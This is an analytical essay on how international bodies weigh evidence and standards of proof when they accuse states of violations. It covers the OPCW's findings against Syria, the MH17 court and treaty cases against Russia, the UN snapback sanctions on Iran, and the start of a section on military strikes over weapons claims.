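The IIT's first report reached the Executive Council in July 2020. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls it the secretariat's first formal charge that a member had used chemical weapons, though the IIT maintained that it had no authority to find noncompliance. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, but Syria did not.

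On 21 April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council and could no longer stand for election to the Council or hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. The suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had taken the required steps. Syria was the first member to receive this penalty, but it had little effect on Syria. The country was still bound by the convention, and it faced no economic measures from the UN, where in February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions based on the Mechanism's findings.

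### Three objections to the IIT

Russia argued that the OPCW had exceeded its powers because only the Security Council may assign blame (Sputnik, 2020). The convention lets the Conference review compliance and decide any matter within the treaty's scope, and requires the secretariat to carry out the tasks it receives. It also requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report information that might identify a weapon's origin. Naming a perpetrator goes further than tracing a weapon's origin, so Russia had an arguable point about the breadth of the mandate. But nothing in the convention reserves attribution for the Security Council. Russia had voted for an investigation of this kind in 2015, and its main objection to the OPCW's process was that it could not veto it.

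A more serious objection is that reasonable grounds are too weak a basis for accusing a state of a war crime. The usual reply is that the IIT only investigates, and that courts or the OPCW's governing bodies decide what follows. But no court has tried Syria, and the governments that suspended its rights did not examine the evidence under a stricter standard, so it is misleading to compare the IIT's findings to an arrest, which can lead to a trial.

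Reasonable grounds was still an adequate standard for what the Conference did. The Conference suspended Syria after the government had ignored the Council's request, which was simple to prove, and the suspension was mild and reversible. However, an innocent government could not have complied, because it would have had no weapons to declare. The undeclared bombs found in 2026 show that Syria did have such weapons, but the Conference could not have known this for certain in 2021. Reasonable grounds would have been a much poorer basis for an irreversible penalty.

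Newspapers and advocates also restate the formula with varying degrees of certainty. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* reported that the OPCW had "concluded with confidence", while Asharq Al-Awsat wrote in its headline on Saraqib that the air force "may have" dropped a bomb, although both findings used the same standard.

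Critics also point out that investigators rarely visited the sites. The Mechanism agreed that visits would have helped it confirm locations, collect comparison samples and find new witnesses. The IIT answers that it repeatedly asked Syria for access, which the Security Council had ordered Syria to grant. It could still rely on videos whose place and time forensic institutes had checked, fragments with a documented history and satellite images. A state should not benefit from keeping inspectors out, but its obstruction does not strengthen the remaining evidence. The objection is strongest in chlorine cases such as the one at the Ltamenah hospital.

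### Separating the violation from the attribution

Any claim about who broke a treaty is less certain than the claim that someone did, because it adds something that could be false. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that someone used sarin. If someone did, they are 90% sure that it was the air force, and if it was the air force, they are 60% sure that a particular general gave the order. The chance that the air force used sarin is then about 86%, and the chance that the general ordered it is about 51%. If the investigators had to give one verdict on all three claims, they would either withhold a nearly certain finding that sarin was used or accuse the general with only slightly better than even odds of being right.

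Separating the question of whether an attack took place from the question of who carried it out also helped inspectors get into Syria, which accepted a mission that could not accuse it. They collected and kept blood, soil and metal while these were still fresh. The IIT could use the cylinder from Kafr Zita nine years after the attack because the Fact-Finding Mission had taken it into custody within about six months. When the vetoes ended the Mechanism, the mission could still establish whether attacks had taken place.

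The drawback was that most attacks were never attributed to anyone. By June 2019 the mission had found use or likely use in 39 incidents. The Mechanism had attributed six of them, and the IIT has since attributed another six, along with the 2016 Kafr Zita attack, which was added to the list later. Nobody has officially been held responsible for the other 27. A government that expects investigators to confirm an attack without naming the perpetrator can deny everything and wait. In Syria, Assad's government fell before the last of these findings came out.

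Although the two questions differ, assigning them to separate bodies also created avoidable problems. The Mechanism took the mission's material "as is" and did not re-examine its sources, so it could have repeated any errors the mission made. Evidence such as a crater or a dented cylinder bears on both questions, yet the OPCW treated its engineer's dissent on Douma as a matter for the next team. It would have been better for one team, or two working at the same time, to collect evidence on both questions from the start and then publish separate findings with a level of confidence for each. Syria might have refused to admit such a team in 2014, when the OPCW needed its consent. A treaty that gave inspectors both tasks before any dispute arose would remove the need for the suspected state's consent.

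## The downing of flight MH17

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and opposing parties have since argued over the evidence before judges. Syria's lawyers and the OPCW's investigators have not done so, because no court has tried the Syrian state for its chemical attacks. In the MH17 case, a Dutch criminal court convicted three separatist commanders of murder. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and the European Court of Human Rights both held Russia responsible. The International Court of Justice ruled on a case involving the crash without deciding who had caused it, and Russia's appeal against the ICAO decision is now pending there.

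### The Dutch trial

The aircraft was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 and came down in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine formed a Joint Investigation Team and proposed an international tribunal, but Russia vetoed it in the Security Council in July 2015. The trial therefore took place in the Netherlands, to which Ukraine transferred its jurisdiction.

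Prosecutors charged three Russians and a Ukrainian, all commanders in the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic, but did not accuse any of them of firing the missile. None came to court, and only Oleg Pulatov sent lawyers.

The District Court of The Hague found that the missile was fired from a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft system, in a farm field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. Its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) sets out several unrelated kinds of evidence. Photographs from two towns showed a smoke trail, and their lines of sight crossed slightly west of the village. Satellite images showed that part of the field had darkened between 16 and 20 July. In intercepted calls on the morning of the crash, separatists talked about taking a Buk to "Pervomaiske", and phone-mast records matched the launcher's route. A video from 17 July showed the launcher carrying four missiles,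 and a video from the next morning showed one missing.

A separatist fighter, known only as M58, had seen the launch. Pulatov's lawyers questioned him for several days. His accounts varied on times and distances, and the judges gave those details little weight. They trusted his account of the firing itself and of his comrades' horror when they realised they had hit a passenger plane, because he was unlikely to misremember either.

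Investigators also recovered a piece of metal shaped like part of a bow tie from the body of a crew member. Only the newer Buk warhead contains bow-tie fragments. The defence objected that the piece, at 5.7 grams, was too light. But when experts detonated such a warhead, some fragments that had weighed 8.1 grams weighed only 2.5 grams afterwards. The judges considered each kind of evidence strong by itself, and concluded that together they left "no reasonable doubt".

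Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, had calculated a different launch site, near Zaroshchenske. The judges required its calculations to be transparent and reproducible, and experts from two other institutes agreed that its methods were not transparent. The judges did not treat the company's interest in the outcome as sufficient reason to reject its work. The defence also suggested that a Ukrainian crew had been aiming at an Air India flight, but that aircraft was already far out of range, and the launcher's radar would have been pointing east while MH17 approached from the north-west.

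The criminal standard mattered most in the judges' findings on the individual men. Sergey Dubinskiy had ordered the launcher's transport and Leonid Kharchenko had escorted it. Pulatov knew about the Buk and met the convoy, but the judges acquitted him because his calls to its crew did not connect and nothing showed that he could have overruled Dubinskiy's order. They could not establish that Igor Girkin, the separatists' defence minister, knew of this launcher before it fired, but they convicted him because he had authority over such weapons and, in their view, accepted their use. Even a strict standard of proof applies only to the facts that the law requires, and Dutch law did not require Girkin to have known of this particular launcher.

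Only one of the four defendants had lawyers, and he was the only one acquitted. This may be a coincidence, since the judges relied on the same intercepted calls in all four cases and rejected most of his lawyers' arguments. But the other three had no one in court to dispute their roles.

The judges also criticised the prosecutors for publishing evidence online during the trial, in "blatant disregard" of a court decision, but found that the trial had remained fair. The judges could not establish who was in the crew or who gave the order to fire. They thought the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that this was still murder because the accused had no right to shoot at military aircraft either. In February 2023 the investigators said there were strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the weapon, but not enough evidence to prosecute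 anyone else.

### Three cases against Russia

A criminal court tries individuals, so the convictions did not settle whether Russia had broken international law. The cases on that question were brought under different treaties.

| Body | Question | Standard of proof | Burden of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District Court of The Hague, November 2022 | Did four men cause the crash and murder those on board? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prosecutors | Three convictions, one acquittal |
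| International Court of Justice, January 2024 | Did Russia break a treaty against financing terrorism? | Not needed for MH17 | Ukraine | No decision on who was responsible |
| ICAO Council, May 2025 | Did Russia break the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft? | In dispute on appeal | Australia and the Netherlands | Breach |
| European Court of Human Rights, July 2025 | Did Russia violate the victims' and relatives' human rights? | Beyond reasonable doubt, with room for inference | Not fixed on one side | Violations |

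Ukraine sued under the terrorism financing treaty because Russia had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes about it. The judges held that "funds" in the treaty means resources provided for their monetary value, which excludes weapons. Supplying a Buk therefore fell outside the treaty, however strong the evidence. The judges found only that Russia had failed to investigate people whom Ukraine accused of financing the separatists. The Nightly's headline, *International Court of Justice throws out Ukraine’s MH17 and reparations claims*, is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the judges had cleared Russia.

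Australia and the Netherlands had jointly held Russia responsible in May 2018 and tried to negotiate. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands and Australia submit complaint against Russia* (2022), Russia broke off the talks, and the two countries went to ICAO in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Value the Markets' *Russia is responsible for downing MH17 over Ukraine in 2014* says the International Court of Justice was not an option because Russia does not recognise its jurisdiction, but this is true only of the Court's general jurisdiction. Article 84 of the Convention sends disputes to the ICAO Council first and then allows an appeal to the Court.

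Like the IAEA Board, the Council is made up of governments, 36 in all, but it must follow a more court-like procedure. A member can't vote on a dispute it is party to, and both sides make written and oral submissions. The Council upheld its jurisdiction before considering the facts, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*. Russia then withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing* (2025).

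On 12 May 2025 the Council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law", its first ruling on the substance of any dispute. ICAO announced the finding that day, and the reasoned decision followed on 30 June. The quoted wording resembles the rule for cases in which a state does not appear before the International Court of Justice, and it does not specify how sure the members had to be.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 9 July 2025 on an application the Netherlands made in 2020. The court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but strong, clear and consistent inferences can meet that standard. It does not place the burden of proof strictly on one side, because judges can seek evidence themselves and draw conclusions when a government withholds information only it has. The judges held Russia responsible for the deaths and, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European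 Court of Human Rights* (2025), for the additional suffering its denials and obstruction of the investigations caused the relatives. They did not decide whether the missile crew were Russian soldiers or separatists, because they considered Russia responsible for both. Russia did not attend the hearings, and the Kremlin called the judgment "void", as *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine* reports.

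These three decisions agree, but they do not rest on three independent investigations. The ICAO Council relied on the work of the Joint Investigation Team and the Dutch Safety Board, and the European Court also had the Dutch findings before it. If the investigators had made a serious mistake, all three bodies might have repeated it. The best reason to think the investigators made no such mistake is that the trial in the Netherlands gave opposing lawyers and experts a real opportunity to find one.

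### Russia's appeal

Russia appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025, its first case there as an applicant. According to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*, Russia's foreign ministry objected that one interested party, the Netherlands, had run the technical and criminal investigations and that another, Ukraine, had supplied most of the facts. JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision* reports that Russia also called the Council's standards of proof "improper" and suggested that separatists had captured the launcher from the Ukrainian army. The investigators had traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

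Russia could also win without overturning any factual findings. Under Article 89, the Chicago Convention does not affect states' "freedom of action" in case of war. Russia argues that the Council therefore had no power to judge an incident in an armed conflict. The Council read the article as protecting only military operations that comply with the law of war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, argues that a state that starts a war by aggression cannot use the exception at all, but he grants that no authoritative body has found Russian aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

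The Dutch judgment helps Russia on this point because the judges found that the war was international. They based this on Russia's "overall control" over the separatists since mid-May 2014, which it exercised through money, weapons, training, appointments and some joint planning. Russia has always denied this control, and that denial counted against the accused, because fighters whom no state acknowledges as its own have no right to a soldier's immunity. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, but Russia's claim to a belligerent's freedom of action is awkward given its denial that it took part.

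Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the judges to re-examine both law and fact, which they have never had to do in an ICAO appeal. In a 2020 case they declined to annul a legally correct decision over procedural faults alone, so Russia's procedural complaints may achieve little. Foysal also thinks the judges should defer somewhat to the Council's view that the Dutch reports were reliable. That seems doubtful, because the Council's members are governments, they heard only one side in the final phase, and one of the winning parties had helped to write the reports. The judges would have better reasons to trust the evidence if they examined it themselves.

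In November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the appeal rested on nine grounds and had reached the merits stage, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). She described the Council's decision as frozen, which is correct because the Chicago Convention suspends such a decision until the appeal is over.

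### How sure the International Court of Justice has to be

The Court's statute does not set a standard of proof, so the judges will have to choose one from their own case law. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court accepted inferences as proof beyond reasonable doubt that Albania had known about the mines in its waters. It rejected Britain's further suggestion that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, because a charge that grave needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

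Nicaragua's case against the United States, decided in 1986, is closer to MH17 because the accused government withdrew from the proceedings. The judges held that a state's absence does not let its opponent win automatically. They had to reach the same certainty as in any other case and, so far as the nature of the case permitted, find the facts supported by "convincing evidence". They gave particular weight to senior officials' admissions against their own government's interest. They found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the Contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' crimes, because the evidence did not prove that it had directed the operations in which the rebels committed them.

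The strictest wording comes from Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, decided in 2007. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of "exceptional gravity", and applied the same standard to whether the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the lesser charges of failing to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court's judgment against Myanmar in November 2026 shows that a charge of genocide can succeed, and that the Court gives more weight to evidence collected with a criminal trial in mind, as the MH17 investigators' evidence was.

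The 2003 *Oil Platforms* case may be the closest precedent on the facts. The United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit a tanker near Kuwait and for a mine that damaged a warship. It produced satellite images and a witness to missile launches, but the judges found the evidence on the tanker insufficient. They called the evidence on the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Because the United States had the burden of proof, it lost on both points.

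Mistakenly attacking an airliner is a very serious charge, but less grave than genocide, so the ICJ will probably require something like convincing evidence. The findings on the missile and the launch site should satisfy any of the Court's standards. Attributing the attack to Russia is harder. The ICJ has rejected "overall control" as the test for holding a state responsible for an armed group's acts. Under its own "effective control" test, the state must have directed the particular operation. The European Court of Human Rights uses the same term, but mainly for a state's control of territory, which is easier to show.

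If the crew were separatists, supplying the launcher would therefore probably not be enough to make Russia responsible. If they were Russian soldiers, Russia would be responsible whoever commanded them. A Russian crew is likely because the launcher came from Russia and went back there, it needed a highly trained crew, and Girkin had asked Moscow for anti-aircraft weapons with specialists to operate them. But a judge who was 99% sure about the missile and 85% sure that the crew were Russian soldiers would be only about 84% sure of the case against Russia on this basis. That would meet the clear and convincing standard, but probably not the fully conclusive one.

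### Delay and consent

The Dutch verdict came eight years and four months after the crash, and the ICAO and European decisions came more than two years after that. Some of the delay was needed for a fair hearing. The trial lasted 32 months, partly because the defence asked the court to have alternative explanations investigated again, according to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group. The failed talks and the choice of a new forum also added to the delay. By comparison, the Joint Investigative Mechanism took less than seven months to blame Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. A government that had to decide quickly on sanctions could not have waited for the courts, and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia within weeks of the crash.

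Final rulings can still go unenforced. The Dutch verdicts became final because nobody appealed, but none of the convicted men has gone to a Dutch prison. The European judgment is also final, and Russia ignores it. The International Court of Justice's rulings bind the parties and cannot be appealed, but the court cannot enforce them.

The court's published reasons are more useful than any of this to someone who wants to know what happened. Even a reader who distrusts the Netherlands can follow why the judges rejected Zaroshchenske as the launch site and why they acquitted Pulatov. Members of the IAEA Board have never had to explain their votes like this. It is less certain how much hearing the accused helps, because Russia attended only when it chose to. Judges can partly make up for an absent party by questioning the accuser's evidence themselves, but they do not know what evidence the absent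 party would have brought.

Each case against Russia was possible only because Russia had agreed to the relevant treaty long before anyone accused it over MH17. The treaty also limited the questions that could be decided, which is why Ukraine could lose on the meaning of "funds" without any judge deciding who fired the missile. The Soviet Union accepted the Chicago Convention's dispute settlement clause, Article 84, when it joined the convention in 1970. Russia was therefore already bound by 2014, when it had strong reasons to refuse such a clause.

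## Security Council sanctions on Iran, 2006 to 2026

Unlike the judges in the MH17 cases, the UN Security Council does not have to explain which evidence it accepted and why, even when it imposes sanctions on a whole country. Between 2006 and 2010 it adopted six resolutions against Iran, none of which found that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme. In 2025 three governments brought the sanctions back by notifying the Council that they believed Iran had broken its commitments, and nobody had to verify that belief. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned.

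### Article 39 of the Charter

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council "shall determine" whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then make recommendations, order measures such as embargoes and asset freezes under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Such decisions need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out these decisions.

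The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term to civil wars, terrorism and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. A threat concerns what may happen, so a state can pose one without having broken any treaty, and not every treaty breach is a threat.

No text sets a standard of proof for the Security Council's decision or provides for an appeal. The International Court of Justice said in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that it had no power of judicial review over the Council. In 1995 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the Council's discretion under Article 39 as very wide, though not unlimited. An accused government can argue its case at a Council meeting, but the members do not have to answer it.

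### Six resolutions without a finding on weapons

The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council adopted its first binding resolution that July. The Council cited IAEA reports in which the agency listed unanswered questions, some with a possible military dimension, and could not rule out undeclared nuclear material in Iran. On that basis it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, a step the Board had described as voluntary ten months earlier.

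| Resolution | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Ordered Iran to suspend enrichment |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Banned trade in enrichment and missile technology, froze assets |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Banned Iranian arms exports |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Added travel bans and cargo inspections |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Repeated the earlier demands |
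| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Banned heavy weapons sales and work on nuclear-capable missiles, set up a panel of experts |

The Council did not expressly determine in any of these resolutions that Iran was a threat to the peace. It expressed concern about "proliferation risks" and acted under Articles 40 and 41. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, it did determine that there was a "clear threat". Lawyers can treat the determination on Iran as implied, since the Council needed one to act under those articles, but the members never had to agree on what the threat was.

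The order to suspend enrichment also changed what had to be proved. Proving that Iran wanted a bomb depended on disputed documents, but its enrichment of uranium was not in dispute, because inspectors visited the plant at Natanz and Iran proudly announced its progress. The Council based each round of sanctions on Iran's failure to comply with the order. Iran objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its right to peaceful nuclear energy, but under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over those under other treaties.

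In December 2007, American intelligence agencies published their conclusion that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. Three months later, the Council tightened the sanctions with no votes against. The American estimate had weakened the suspicion behind the sanctions, but their legal ground remained because Iran was still enriching uranium.

The Council therefore added legal force to the Board's finding, so governments that doubted the case against Iran still had to freeze assets and stop shipments. It did not add proof, because it had no inspectors of its own in Iran and relied on the IAEA's. Russia and China had no wish to harm Iran and still voted for all six resolutions, so they probably did find Iran's explanations unsatisfactory. But they also had other reasons to vote in favour, such as heading off an attack on Iran or softening the sanctions that the Americans wanted.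 In 2002 the Council voted unanimously for resolution 1441 on Iraq, a few months before an invasion to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. An official who cites the six resolutions to show that Iran was building a bomb is relying on the IAEA's unanswered questions.

### How snapback worked

In July 2015 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, according to United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The resolution provided for lifting the earlier sanctions once Iran had taken its first steps. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but expected Russia or China to veto any new resolution. The negotiators solved this by reversing the question on which the Council would vote:

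1. A participant in the deal notified the Council of an issue that it believed to be "significant non-performance" of commitments under the deal.
2. Any Council member could then propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to, as NUFDI's *E3 Prepared to Trigger Snapback by End of August*, by an Iranian-American advocacy group, explains.
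3. The Council had 30 days from the notification to adopt that resolution, which needed nine votes and no veto.
4. If it did not adopt the resolution, the six old resolutions applied again from midnight GMT at the end of the thirtieth day.

Because a permanent member could veto only a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, France or Britain could restore them alone, and Russia and China could not prevent it.

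The notifying government only had to believe that the breach it alleged had occurred, which is less than even suspicion, the lowest of the usual standards of proof, requires. By contrast, the Council asked the head of the IAEA in the same resolution to report if he had "reasonable grounds to believe" there was an issue of concern affecting the deal, according to the United Nations' summary. The deal allowed a three-member advisory board to examine a dispute, but its opinion would not have been binding, and the Council only expressed an intention to take such opinions into account.

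There were good reasons to leave a standard of proof out of the procedure for restoring sanctions. Some body would have had to decide whether the standard was met, and the only one available was the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto the decision. Iran had also accepted the procedure in return for sanctions relief, and the procedure only restored earlier sanctions.

The resolution did not say who would decide whether a notification was valid. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, sent a notification and a month later declared the sanctions restored. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members rejected this, mainly because the United States was no longer a participant, and almost every government ignored it. Although the resolution made the procedure automatic, its effect depended on how many governments accepted it.

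### The notification of August 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, used the procedure on 28 August 2025. The E3 (2025) wrote to the Council that they believed Iran to be in significant non-performance "based on clear factual evidence". In a separate statement, they said Iran had a stock of highly enriched uranium that had no civilian justification and was large enough, by the IAEA's measure, for more than nine bombs.

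The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67%, and the IAEA had measured uranium enriched to 60%. Iran had itself announced many of the steps it took beyond the deal's limits. A tribunal could easily have found from this evidence that Iran had exceeded them.

Iran's excuse would have been harder to judge than the amount of uranium it had enriched, which everyone knew. The United States had abandoned the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and the deal recorded that Iran would treat this as grounds to stop performing its commitments. Iran could therefore tell the Council that it "has not breached" the deal, despite its enrichment. The dispute was over whether one partner's withdrawal released Iran from its promises to the others, and resolution 2231 did not require anyone to decide that. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue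 Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that the British representative told the Council that a notification by a participant was "all that is required".

On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour (Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria), nine voted against and two abstained. The draft fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records that France had asked Iran to disclose where its highly enriched uranium was and had called this "a minimal demand".

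These votes do not reliably indicate what the members thought of the evidence. South Korea abstained to encourage diplomacy, and Sierra Leone opposed the extension because it contained no deadlines for Iran. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, which was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so diplomats give two different dates.

### Whether the sanctions are in force

Russia told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia and China have since argued that the notification was invalid because the Europeans, whom the Russian ambassador called "chronic violators", had broken the deal themselves. They also argue that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme has therefore ended. In a later letter, the E3 (2025)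 replied that they had followed the procedure "to the letter", and that rejecting the result contradicted Article 25 of the Charter.

The argument about expiry fails unless the notification was invalid. Under paragraph 9 of resolution 2231, the ten-year termination does not happen if the old sanctions have already returned, and they returned three weeks before the termination date.

The E3 have the better case on the text, because nothing in the procedure required the notifying government to have kept its own commitments. The argument about their own conduct still has some substance. In October 2023 they kept missile-related and other sanctions that the deal required them to lift. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice had accepted the general principle that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. But they had kept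 their promises for several years after the United States left the deal.

But no one has the authority to impose that reading on Russia and China. The Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which would not be binding but would include the Court's reasons. Until something like that happens, the sanctions remain law in Britain and France, while Russia and China treat them as having no legal force.

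### The Council in 2026

The dispute has since taken up much of the Council's work on Iran. On 9 June and 10 July 2026 Russia forced votes on whether members could discuss the subject, and lost both by 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions. In June the United States complained that two members were blocking the sanctions committee's regular report, according to the United Nations. At the July meeting, UN political chief Rosemary DiCarlo reported that the IAEA had lost track of nuclear material and equipment across all of Iran's declared facilities and did not expect to recover this knowledge (transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*).

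Two months later the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council. In 2006 the report had come before the sanctions, but in 2026 the sanctions had already been back for almost a year, at least for the governments that recognised them, so the report could trigger little further action. FDD, a Washington think tank hostile to the Iranian government, presents the report's value as a "clear political message" in *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reported the next day that Russia and China were still blocking the committee's work.

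On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to renew the panel of experts that was meant to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained. The veto did not affect the sanctions, which have no end date, or the committee that oversees them, which has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out. But the panel needed a new mandate every year, so the veto ended it.

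The panel had never started work. The Secretary-General had proposed its members a year earlier, but the committee never approved them, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The veto still did lasting damage, because snapback protected only the sanctions' legal force from a veto, and the panel was the only part of the restored system responsible for collecting evidence. France suggested that it would look at other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team of the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, similar to the one that replaced the UN's North Korea panel after a Russian veto in 2024. Such a team could gather useful evidence, but outsiders would have more reason to check its work because all four governments have accused Iran.

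The veto led to a General Assembly debate on 1 October, where China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). When the Council met on 27 October to discuss the Board's report, Russia denied that the meeting was legal, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). Al-Monitor reported that many saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

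Changed relations between the permanent members, rather than the evidence, explain why the Council acted in 2006 and could not in 2026. In 2006 Iran had only just begun to enrich uranium at Natanz, to a level that suits power reactors but not bombs. Inspectors now cannot account for enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, partly because Iran's accusers bombed the plants. No improvement in the evidence would have gotten a new resolution past Russia's veto.

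### People on the sanctions lists

The Council also sanctions individuals, and in those cases courts did force it to consider evidence. In October 2001 its committee on Al-Qaida listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European measure as it applied to him, because he had had no chance to answer the allegations. The judges claimed the power to review only the European law that put the Council's decision into effect, not the decision itself.

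The European Commission then gave Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. In 2013 the court ruled for him again, holding that a listing needs "a sufficiently solid factual basis" and that European authorities must support at least one of their reasons with evidence. Kadi did not have to prove the allegations false.

The Council had meanwhile created an Ombudsperson, in December 2009, to review requests from people on the Al-Qaida list. The first, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, asked in each case whether there was enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible" basis for the listing. This test is close to "reasonable grounds to believe" and well below the criminal standard, but it was the first standard of proof anyone had applied systematically to the Council's sanctions lists. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after such a review. The UN Security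 Council (2015) later welcomed the office's work and acknowledged "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to its own measures.

Under rules in place since 2011, a person whom the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name on, or one of them takes the case to the full Council. Like snapback, removal is automatic unless enough governments object, but it favours the accused and follows an independent review of the evidence.

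The Ombudsperson has no authority over the Iran list. An Iranian engineer or company whose name returned to it in September 2025 can only send a removal request to a UN office, which passes it on to governments. European courts do review the EU's own sanctions. In 2013 they upheld the removal from the EU list of Fulmen, an Iranian company accused of supplying equipment to the enrichment plant at Fordow, because EU governments had produced no evidence for the accusation.

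The Council gave individuals a reviewer largely because judges had shown that they would otherwise refuse to enforce its lists. No court can put similar pressure on the Council over sanctions on a state, but governments could still agree in advance to a similar review. The nuclear deal's advisory board was supposed to give its opinion within 15 days, which would have fitted within the 30-day snapback procedure. In 2025 such a board could have quickly confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limits and spent the rest of its time on whether the American withdrawal excused Iran.

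## Military action in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Military action, unlike sanctions, cannot be reversed if it turns out to be based on a mistake. Governments attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran over alleged weapons violations without clear authorisation from the Security Council. The findings that international bodies had made before these attacks varied widely.

| Start of attack | International findings at the time | Attackers' main claim | Later evidence |
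|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 20 March 2003 | Iraq had not accounted for its old weapons | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones | No stockpiles, no active programmes |
| Syria, 7 April 2017 | None on the attack at Khan Shaykhun | Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin | Investigators agreed in October 2017 |
| Syria, 14 April 2018 | None on the attack at Douma | Syrian forces had used chlorine, perhaps also sarin | Chlorine confirmed in 2019, the government blamed in 2023; no sign of sarin |
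| Iran, 13 June 2025 | Iran had not cooperated over old nuclear material | Iran was secretly speeding up work on a bomb | No public confirmation |
| Iran, 28 February 2026 | The same finding, with inspectors shut out of the bombed sites | Several, including missiles and a rebuilt nuclear programme | American intelligence had seen no attempt to rebuild enrichment |

### Iraq's duty to account for its weapons

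After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and give them up under supervision. Iraq hid many of them. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden and kept few records. It did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors left in December 1998 with many questions still open.

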